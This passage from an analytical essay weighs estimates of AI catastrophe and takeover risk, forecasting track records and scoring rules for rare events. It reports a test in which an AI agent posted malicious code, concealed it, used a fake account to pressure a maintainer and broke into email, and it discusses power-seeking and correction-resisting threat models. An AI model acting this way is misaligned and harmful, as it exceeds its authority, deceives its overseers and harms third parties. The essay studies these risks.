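| New, much more intelligent species | Share of other species it drives extinct | 6.69% | 0.524% |
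| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Asteroids, supernovae and other known threats | Chance of human extinction | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

In the first row, the same inputs give results that differ by a factor of about 425. The inputs range from less than one part in ten billion to a half, depending on whether one looks at land, biomass or something else. This row is about resources, so neither figure is a probability of extinction.

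The choice of reference class matters even more. Using the arithmetic mean, the extinction estimate based on intelligent species is over a thousand times the one based on asteroids and similar threats. Freitas-Groff's starting estimates for human extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The high estimates depend heavily on treating AI as a new species, which a sceptic would dispute.

Inventions have never caused human extinction, so their raw base rate is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard correction that, after n cases without extinction, estimates the chance for the next one as 0.5/(n + 1). This gives about 6% after 7 cases and 0.6% after 81, which together span close to the full range of the study's estimates for this class. The estimate therefore depends largely on whether one counts individual inventions or broad categories.

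Freitas-Groff warns that the work is rough. The geometric mean given for the chance that a current AI system kills everyone is 0.139%, which cannot be right because the largest input is 0.104% and no average can exceed its largest input. The study is more useful for showing which comparisons lead to high or low estimates than for any single percentage.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by Alex Bates, also uses averages to reach its low estimate, a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. He based the questions on Carlsmith's premises but told respondents to assume that someone had built AGI. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, and when Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

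Bates then drew a value for each step from the spread of answers, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times. A single very low draw makes the whole product low, so more than half of the results were below 3%. Bates concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world and that people who worry about AI overestimate the danger.

The first conclusion may be right, but the second doesn't follow. If the draws are independent, the average of all the products is the product of the averages, which is still about 18.7%. The 1.6% describes a typical draw. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or hard, with a 30% risk. The overall probability of catastrophe is the average of the two risks, 15.5%, while their geometric mean is only 5.5%.

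The assumption that the draws are independent is also doubtful. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may well expect a misaligned AI to be hard to stop, and combining their answer to one question with an optimist's answer to the other loses that correlation. Bates acknowledges that the survey used "alignment" ambiguously, and that the result holds only if catastrophe requires every step in a series to go wrong. Bates's practical advice is more convincing. If the risk is either very low or very high, finding out which is very valuable.

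### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these calculations assume that the argument behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that drops this assumption. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The chance that the model is right and the catastrophe happens is 0.99 × 0.000001, or about one in a million. The chance that the model is wrong and the catastrophe happens is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The total risk is about one in ten thousand, roughly a hundred times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

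A 1% chance of error isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flaws never lead to a retraction. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results.

The formula matters most for extreme estimates. If Carlsmith's argument has a 20% chance of being unsound, and the risk is 1% in that case, his 5% estimate falls to 4.2%. A 95% estimate falls to 78% if the argument for it has the same chance of being unsound and the risk is 10% in that case. An estimate of one in a billion requires an argument with almost no chance of a mistake, and no argument about AI is that reliable.

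But the formula also makes it easy to produce a high risk estimate from ignorance, because the risk if the argument is wrong is usually a guess. titotal illustrates "humility bias" with a man who knows little about supervolcanoes and, to avoid seeming overconfident, gives a major eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years a 5% chance. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. If he gave the scientists a 1% chance of being wrong and used his 5% as the risk in that case, that term alone would come to 1 in 2,000. A base rate from similar alarms would be a better input than his 5%.

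### Why informed people still disagree

In November 2026 Paul Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals that "call the shots", so that a person trying to stop them would do no better than one trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of a takeover in that time at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

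A week later, Christiano gave figures for the next year in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, speaking as a private citizen (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of takeover closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. He gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year at the current pace. He also thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

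Multiplying one third by one half gives about 17%, which is consistent with "significantly above 10%". This is only a rough check, because several approaches together might work better than any one of them, and people could lose control of an AI without a takeover following.

Christiano has recent evidence for the first factor. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his view partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and partly because of METR's work on Anthropic. He worries most about the automation of AI research. He also thinks the companies' security is too weak for them to slow down safely, because a rival could steal their models or methods and race ahead.

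The philosopher David Thorstad, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, doubts that AI research can speed itself up so dramatically. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up the rest of the research, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic counts against this view, though the acceleration may not last.

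titotal's doubts apply more to the second factor, what happens once such a system exists. Even plentiful data on small disasters may say little about extinction. More than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years follow a regular pattern, and extending it to the death of everyone gives a chance of three in a billion over the next 50 years. But this means going about seven orders of magnitude beyond the data, and a slight bend in the line would change the answer a thousandfold. For takeover by AI there isn't even a line to extend.

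titotal also cites a survey in which 912 college graduates gave a median chance of 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. When the researchers gave the same people examples such as the odds of dying by lightning and asked for a "1 in X" chance, the median was 1 in 30 million. The wording of the question changed the answer by a factor of 600,000. Specialists have thought more about the subject and may be steadier, but they influence one another. Carlsmith says that the people he discusses AI risk with most are heavily selected for being worried about it.

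titotal concludes that such estimates are too uncertain to be informative. That is a good reason not to treat Christiano's 10% as a measurement, but it is no reason to think that the true risk is low. If companies really do have a one-in-three chance of building superintelligence within a year, even a small chance of losing control of it would be a serious danger.

### Which premises have evidence behind them

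The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 provide a lot of evidence for Carlsmith's first two premises. AI agents carry out long plans, they have solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, and companies compete to sell them. His estimates of 65% and 80% now look too low. But raising both to 100% increases his total only from 5.1% to 9.9%, and the superforecasters' total from 0.2% to 0.3%. The two totals would still differ by a factor of about 34, so further evidence that AI is capable can't settle much of the disagreement. Rapid progress could still make the later premises more likely by leaving less time to fix problems.

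Evidence on premise 3 is mixed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which examined claims close to Carlsmith's, found many examples of AI systems exploiting badly specified goals, but no public example of one seeking power against its developers' intentions. A 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute came closer to such an example. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software site to complete a challenge. It then hid what it had done, created a fake user to pressure the code's maintainer, and broke into the maintainer's email.

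The agent gained access and influence that nobody had given it, but it did so to complete one assigned task. The incident is not evidence of a lasting aim beyond that task. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) wrote that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried about future ones. These views are compatible because premise 3 is about systems more capable than the ones researchers can test.

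No AI system has caused anything close to the trillion dollars of damage that premise 4 describes. This is only weak evidence against the premise, since most systems so far could not have done that much harm. Carlsmith also points out that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years, until seeking power was worth the risk of detection. Premise 6 is mainly a judgment about what would be lost, and experiments on AI can't settle it.

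Premise 5 rests almost entirely on theory. The argument is that power helps with nearly any long-term goal, so a capable planner with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek power and resist correction. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's view that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Carlsmith accepts that the incentive exists but thinks people might still regain control. Nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and a frightening AI failure could likewise lead to bans or international agreements that look impossible today. He gave this premise 40%, eight times the superforecasters' 5%, and it contributes more than any other premise to the gap between the products of their estimates.

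## How well past forecasts of AI have done

Nobody can yet check a forecast that people will lose control of AI. But many forecasts about earlier steps that could lead to such a loss of control have reached their target dates, and several groups have checked their accuracy. Most of these forecasts cover one to three years and concern test scores, company revenue and how widely people use AI.

### The 2022 tournament

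The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It wanted to know whether people with opposing views of the risks to humanity could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the next few years well had different views about the long run. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the institute has also published the figures as 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

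The forecasting exercise had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone and then joined separate groups. Later the two groups debated each other. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

An organiser in 2022 can't reward anyone for being right about 2100. The institute instead offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted the other participants' forecasts. Beyond that, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, it mostly trusted people with good records to give their honest impressions. These were the medians, most of them from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

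| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

The 3% estimate comes from the AI experts who signed up and stayed, who may not represent AI researchers in general. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from different views of risk in general.

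Hardly any participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for confirmation of what they already believed because their forecasts about 2100 would not be checked in time to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants blamed the written comment threads in which they had argued. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question.

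### What came true by 2025

By 2025 the institute could mark 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
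| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' shows how strongly each outcome favours the experts. The MATH result favours them by 2.3 to 1, and the olympiad result by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which would be very strong evidence for the experts if the outcomes were independent. They aren't, because all four resulted from the rapid improvement of large language models. Together, they probably favour the experts somewhat more than a single outcome would, but by much less than 65 to 1.

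Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their lead on AI is therefore weak evidence that they understood AI better.

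Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

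This is limited evidence in favour of extending trends. The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasts that assume no surprises will usually do well on such questions.

### A panel that keeps forecasting

The institute's newer project collects forecasts about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, far less time than participants spent on the tournament.

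About half of the spread in the experts' answers comes from disagreement between them, and the rest from each person's own uncertainty. The panel began in June 2025, and AI has already overtaken several of its forecasts. The table combines the panel's own reports with the scoring that Todd published in October 2026:

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
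| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard set (programming problems) | Experts: 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the December 2025 survey |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: about 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

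A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the programming test had only 15 problems, so OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five. The best models before it had each solved one, so the improvement is less dramatic than it looks as a percentage.

The time horizon forecast shows more clearly what went wrong. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the year had 8.4 months left. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon at the end of the year would be

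1.5 hours × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours,

which is exactly the experts' median. Superforecasters said 3.5 hours and the public said 3. At the faster pace of one doubling every four months, the answer would have been 6.4 hours. Whatever reasoning the panelists used, they ended up on the long-run trend just as the evidence for a faster one was piling up. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, before the survey had even closed. Todd, who is also on the panel, had forecast 6 hours, and attributes earlier forecasts that were too low to splitting the difference between the slow trend and the fast one.

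Panelists have slightly raised their expectations of AI. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 9 a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

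The median expert still expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. Under the demanding definition used, a commercial system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel would have to agree that it did. A forecaster can be badly wrong about FrontierMath and still be right about when a system will meet that definition.

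The panel's forecasts can also be easy to misunderstand. Its first report gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. Someone who was certain that 23% would choose "rapid" and most would choose something slower would also have answered 23%. The institute changed the wording after a reader complained.

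### Fourteen years early

The panel's second survey, in August and September 2025, asked about the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from 277 experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

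It took about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the company's AI, Claude, had found with some guidance. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

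An expert who said 60% gave the right answer better than even odds, but the proof came surprisingly early. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 would mean about 6% a year, and about 7% for the fourteen months between the survey and the Riemann proof. Anyone who expected AI to get better at mathematics over time should have given those first months an even lower chance.

Other forecasts were further off. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the pace of progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

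Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI because computers can often check the answers. The same forecasters may have been less wrong about fields where computers can't.

### One year ahead

People who took AI seriously early on did better. For a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people predicted how 2025 would go. Most had some experience in AI but not much. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

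| | When they forecast | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
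| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though one was too high. The revenue forecasts were much too low, partly because the survey's starting figure was several months old. But revenue grew almost fivefold from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, while the more bullish respondents expected it to triple, which would have given only $19.2 billion.

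The group also underestimated one kind of danger. OpenAI rates how much its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating would rise from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that AI could help people without expert training make such weapons, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 could.

Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did very slightly worse than the rest, by a margin that could easily be chance. A good result in one year also doesn't guarantee a good result in the next. Cotra came third out of the 421 respondents, but soon found the January 2026 forecast of time horizons much too low. That forecast gave a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours for the end of the year. By February, Cotra's guess on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) was over 100 hours.

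### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a harder test because it predicted a whole sequence of events, not just a few scores. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked how fast each measurable quantity had moved relative to the scenario. Overall, they found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

That figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. The 15 individual predictions average 75%, with a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies own. That preference is reasonable, but it is a judgment, and they were also grading their own predictions.

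Some things, such as revenue, grew faster than in the scenario. The scenario had the leading company earning $18 billion a year by late 2025, when OpenAI was earning about $20 billion. Todd points out that the gap was much larger by September 2026, when the scenario's figure was $38 billion and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than in the scenario. AI's help with research was also well behind the scenario, mostly because the graders had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start, as one of them explained on the blog Second Thoughts.

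Time horizons were growing either about as fast as forecast or more slowly, depending on the comparison. Their pace was 1.04 times that of a typical run of the scenario's model, but only 0.66 times that of the graph the authors had shared, which contained an error.

Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were accurate. AI agents became useful to programmers while remaining unreliable, and personal assistants that order food or book travel struggled to find users. But the scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and Lifland and Kokotajlo now estimate the real lead at zero to two months.

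Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the grade had risen to between 70% and 90% in August. This grade is not quite comparable with February's, because they had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had come in low. They also recorded some clear misses. China's government had not merged its AI companies into one project, and the leading American companies were less secure against theft than in the scenario. The biggest error was predicting a rise in public concern about AI, which the poll they had chosen did not show.

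Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that by November AI was speeding up AI progress by an amount the scenario did not reach until five months later. This had earlier been one of the areas where progress was slowest relative to the scenario. If the calculation is right, the February grade was a poor guide to the rest of the year, at least for the quantity that matters most to the scenario.

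Kokotajlo also uses the grade to make new forecasts. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event that it placed 21 months after publication would take 28 months, and an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, the coder would arrive in early 2028. These forecasts hold only if later events keep the scenario's order and relative spacing. So far the graders have assessed only the part in which people do most of the research, before AI takes over.

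### Effects are harder to call than abilities

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have a mixed record. Forecasters underestimated revenue and slightly underestimated use at work, but they overestimated public concern. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, which a simple "no change" rule would also have predicted.

Some famous predictions about AI deserve their poor reputation. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks prominent public claims about AI and had settled five by September 2026. Only the prediction of a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad had come true. The four misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025.

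Todd judges the heads of AI companies much less harshly, and finds that people would have done well to assume that whatever these executives promised in six months would take six to eighteen. The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the ledger covers the most prominent predictions and counts one that comes true a year late as a miss. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so the prediction about coding was early, but hospitals still employ radiologists long after the predicted date.

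Forecasts of AI have erred in both directions. Cautious forecasters, including most experts, often underestimated what AI would be able to do, while the most detailed fast scenario predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred on most measures. Forecasters in either camp have not shown much skill at predicting effects that depend on how people and institutions respond, beyond expecting slow change.

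### Forecasts over decades

All of these forecasts were short-range. Evidence about forecasts for 20 years or more is scarce, because someone has to record them carefully and then wait. In 2023, Philip Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts of world politics made in 1988 and 1997, which looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time for the border forecasts.

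That is mildly encouraging, because it means long forecasts are not always hopeless and expertise sometimes helps. But Tetlock's team deliberately picked things that change slowly, and countries had been acquiring nuclear weapons and redrawing borders for decades before anyone made a forecast. There is no comparable history for superhuman AI. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term indicators of the long-run outcome.

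### A good record and a figure for catastrophe

The 2022 tournament allowed a direct test of whether the people who have forecast AI best so far see the risk of catastrophe differently from others. The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. The test could easily have missed a weak link, because it used few questions and many were about things that barely changed, but it showed no sign of a strong one.

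The people most and least worried about AI gave fairly similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions, so the results could do little to show which group was right about the long run. The two groups disagreed about what would happen after very capable AI arrived, and the record so far contains almost no evidence on that.

Some forecasters who misjudged capability should still change their risk estimates. The tournament's superforecasters said they would more than quadruple their figure for extinction from AI if they knew AGI or something similar would arrive by 2070. AI has since progressed much faster than they expected, so their 0.38% is probably too low by their own reasoning. But the experts' figure was about eight times as high, at 3%, and they would presumably raise it too, so correcting the mistake about speed would not make the two groups agree.

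The expert panel gave similar answers in May and June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance that AI causes the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when no pace was specified. Evidence of rapid progress is therefore a reason for these experts to move towards their 10% estimate, but it is not evidence that 10% is the right figure for a world with rapid progress.

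*AI 2027* has been right about a good deal, which counts against those who dismissed it as science fiction in 2025. But the predictions that came true were about revenue, chips and coding agents, and someone could have made all of them while still expecting companies to keep control of their AI.

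## Why accuracy scores cannot settle estimates of rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any track record could show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments should not base decisions on these estimates. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. A respected forecaster's number is not enough unless the forecaster can explain where it came from.

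An estimate could rest on past cases or a theory, but Narayanan and Kapoor find neither for extinction by AI. The closest thing to a theory like the physics of asteroid impacts is the assumption that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is far less certain than the physics, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the system.

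That leaves personal judgment as the basis for an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept the case for giving probabilities to one-off events, which Scott Alexander makes in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. But they object that nobody can check forecasters' judgment about extinction by AI. Such an extinction differs from the events on which forecasters have built their records, it may be very unlikely, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

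### Can a score detect inflated risks?

The claim about unlikely events is mathematical, so it can be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports the true probability. G does the same unless it is below a floor of ε = 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so F and G disagree on only 1% of events.

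Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, to have the same chance with the Brier score. They conclude that an evaluator could never detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates tiny risks.

But their calculation assumes F and G answer different questions. Most of the gap between their scores comes from luck, because one may get easier questions or more predictable outcomes. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions, so F and G would get identical scores on every event with a true probability above 1%, and that luck would cancel out.

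The calculation for shared questions is short. Take an event whose true probability p is below ε. G's logarithmic penalty minus F's is

ln(p/ε) if the event happens,

ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)), or about ε − p, if it does not.

The first quantity is negative, so G does better when the event happens. F gains a little each time it doesn't. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities and adding up over all values of p from 0 to ε gives F's average advantage per question:

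mean ≈ ∫₀^ε [p ln(p/ε) + (ε − p)] dp = −ε²/4 + ε²/2 = ε²/4

The variance comes almost entirely from the events that happen:

variance ≈ ∫₀^ε p [ln(p/ε)]² dp = ε²/4

For F to come out ahead 95% of the time, the mean has to be 1.645 standard errors above zero, so the number of questions is

n = 1.645² × variance/mean² ≈ 11/ε²

At ε = 1% that is about 110,000. Only one question in a hundred separates F from G, so a test consisting entirely of rare-event questions would need about 1,100. With the Brier score the mean is about ε³/3 and the variance ε⁴/3, and the answer is similar:

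| Questions needed for 95% confidence | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's order of magnitude | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, with the constants they left out | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The figures in the last two rows are slightly too low because they rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when only five or six of the 1,100 events happen. An exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 1,400 rare-event questions, or 140,000 questions of all kinds.

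A test of 1,400 questions would be a lot of work, but it is possible. *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, estimates that it takes around 100 ordinary questions to tell skill from luck. Larger errors also take fewer questions to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% had been right, the chance of none happening would have been only 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a test of this size can detect a habit of inflating small risks.

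### The events that happen are the sample

The remaining difficulty is that the event would happen in only about seven of the 1,400 questions, and the result depends heavily on those seven. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) proves something similar about forecasts of extreme outcomes, such as the losses that banks must hold capital against. On an ordinary day, the difference between two forecasters' scores depends only on what they forecast, so it provides no evidence about who is right. The effective sample size is the number of days when the outcome goes beyond a forecast, which is about six a year if the forecast is a loss that should be exceeded on 2.5% of trading days.

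With so few events, the standard statistical test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster. Coelho compared models of seven stock indices over 250-day windows. Data from the remaining days contradicted 18.4% of the significant results favouring the less cautious model, compared with 6.9% of those favouring the more cautious one.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the same problem with scores designed to emphasise extreme events. If none has happened yet, the forecaster who gave them the lowest probability gets the best score. Suppose ten independent events each have a true probability of 5%. There is a 60% chance that none happens, and a forecaster who said 0.1% for each would then score better than one who correctly said 5%.

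Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the logarithmic score is extremely sensitive to underestimates, since a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty. But most short forecasting records contain no such event, which complicates their argument because people who dismiss rare dangers then look more accurate than they are.

A better scoring rule may not settle disputes about rare events. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both *proper*, which means forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites a proof that no proper rule can reliably distinguish forecasts that differ only in how they treat extremes. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) instead attributes the difficulty to a shortage of data. If the number of observations multiplied by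 the disputed probability is small, no analysis of those observations can show who is right. This applies to ordinary quantities as well as extremes.

An evaluator can find out in advance whether comparing forecasts by their scores is worthwhile. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before looking at any results, whether the expected amount of data could separate the forecasts. One test in the paper uses up to 20,000 forecasts of events with a probability of 0.1%, enough for about 20 of them to happen, whereas the expected number of scored events for extinction by AI is zero.

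### Does skill carry over?

A forecaster could still take the long test on other rare events, such as floods, coups and bank failures. Passing would show that they don't generally inflate small probabilities, which would be a modest reason to take their estimate for AI more seriously. A forecaster who gave a 1% chance to each of hundreds of events, none of which happened, probably inflates the risk from AI too.

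But someone can forecast floods well without knowing whether a superintelligence would seek power. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this prediction, because predicting elections well takes no knowledge of aliens. A milder version of the problem appeared in the 2022 tournament, where the experts' optimism about technology helped their forecasts about AI but hurt their forecasts about climate technology.

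This part of the argument still holds after the calculation is corrected. There aren't a thousand similar cases of humanity building something smarter than itself, and the person with the best record on other rare events may have the wrong theory of this one. That problem is harder than the shortage of questions suggested by the hundred million figure, which enough tournaments could in principle overcome.

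### Scoring forecasters against each other

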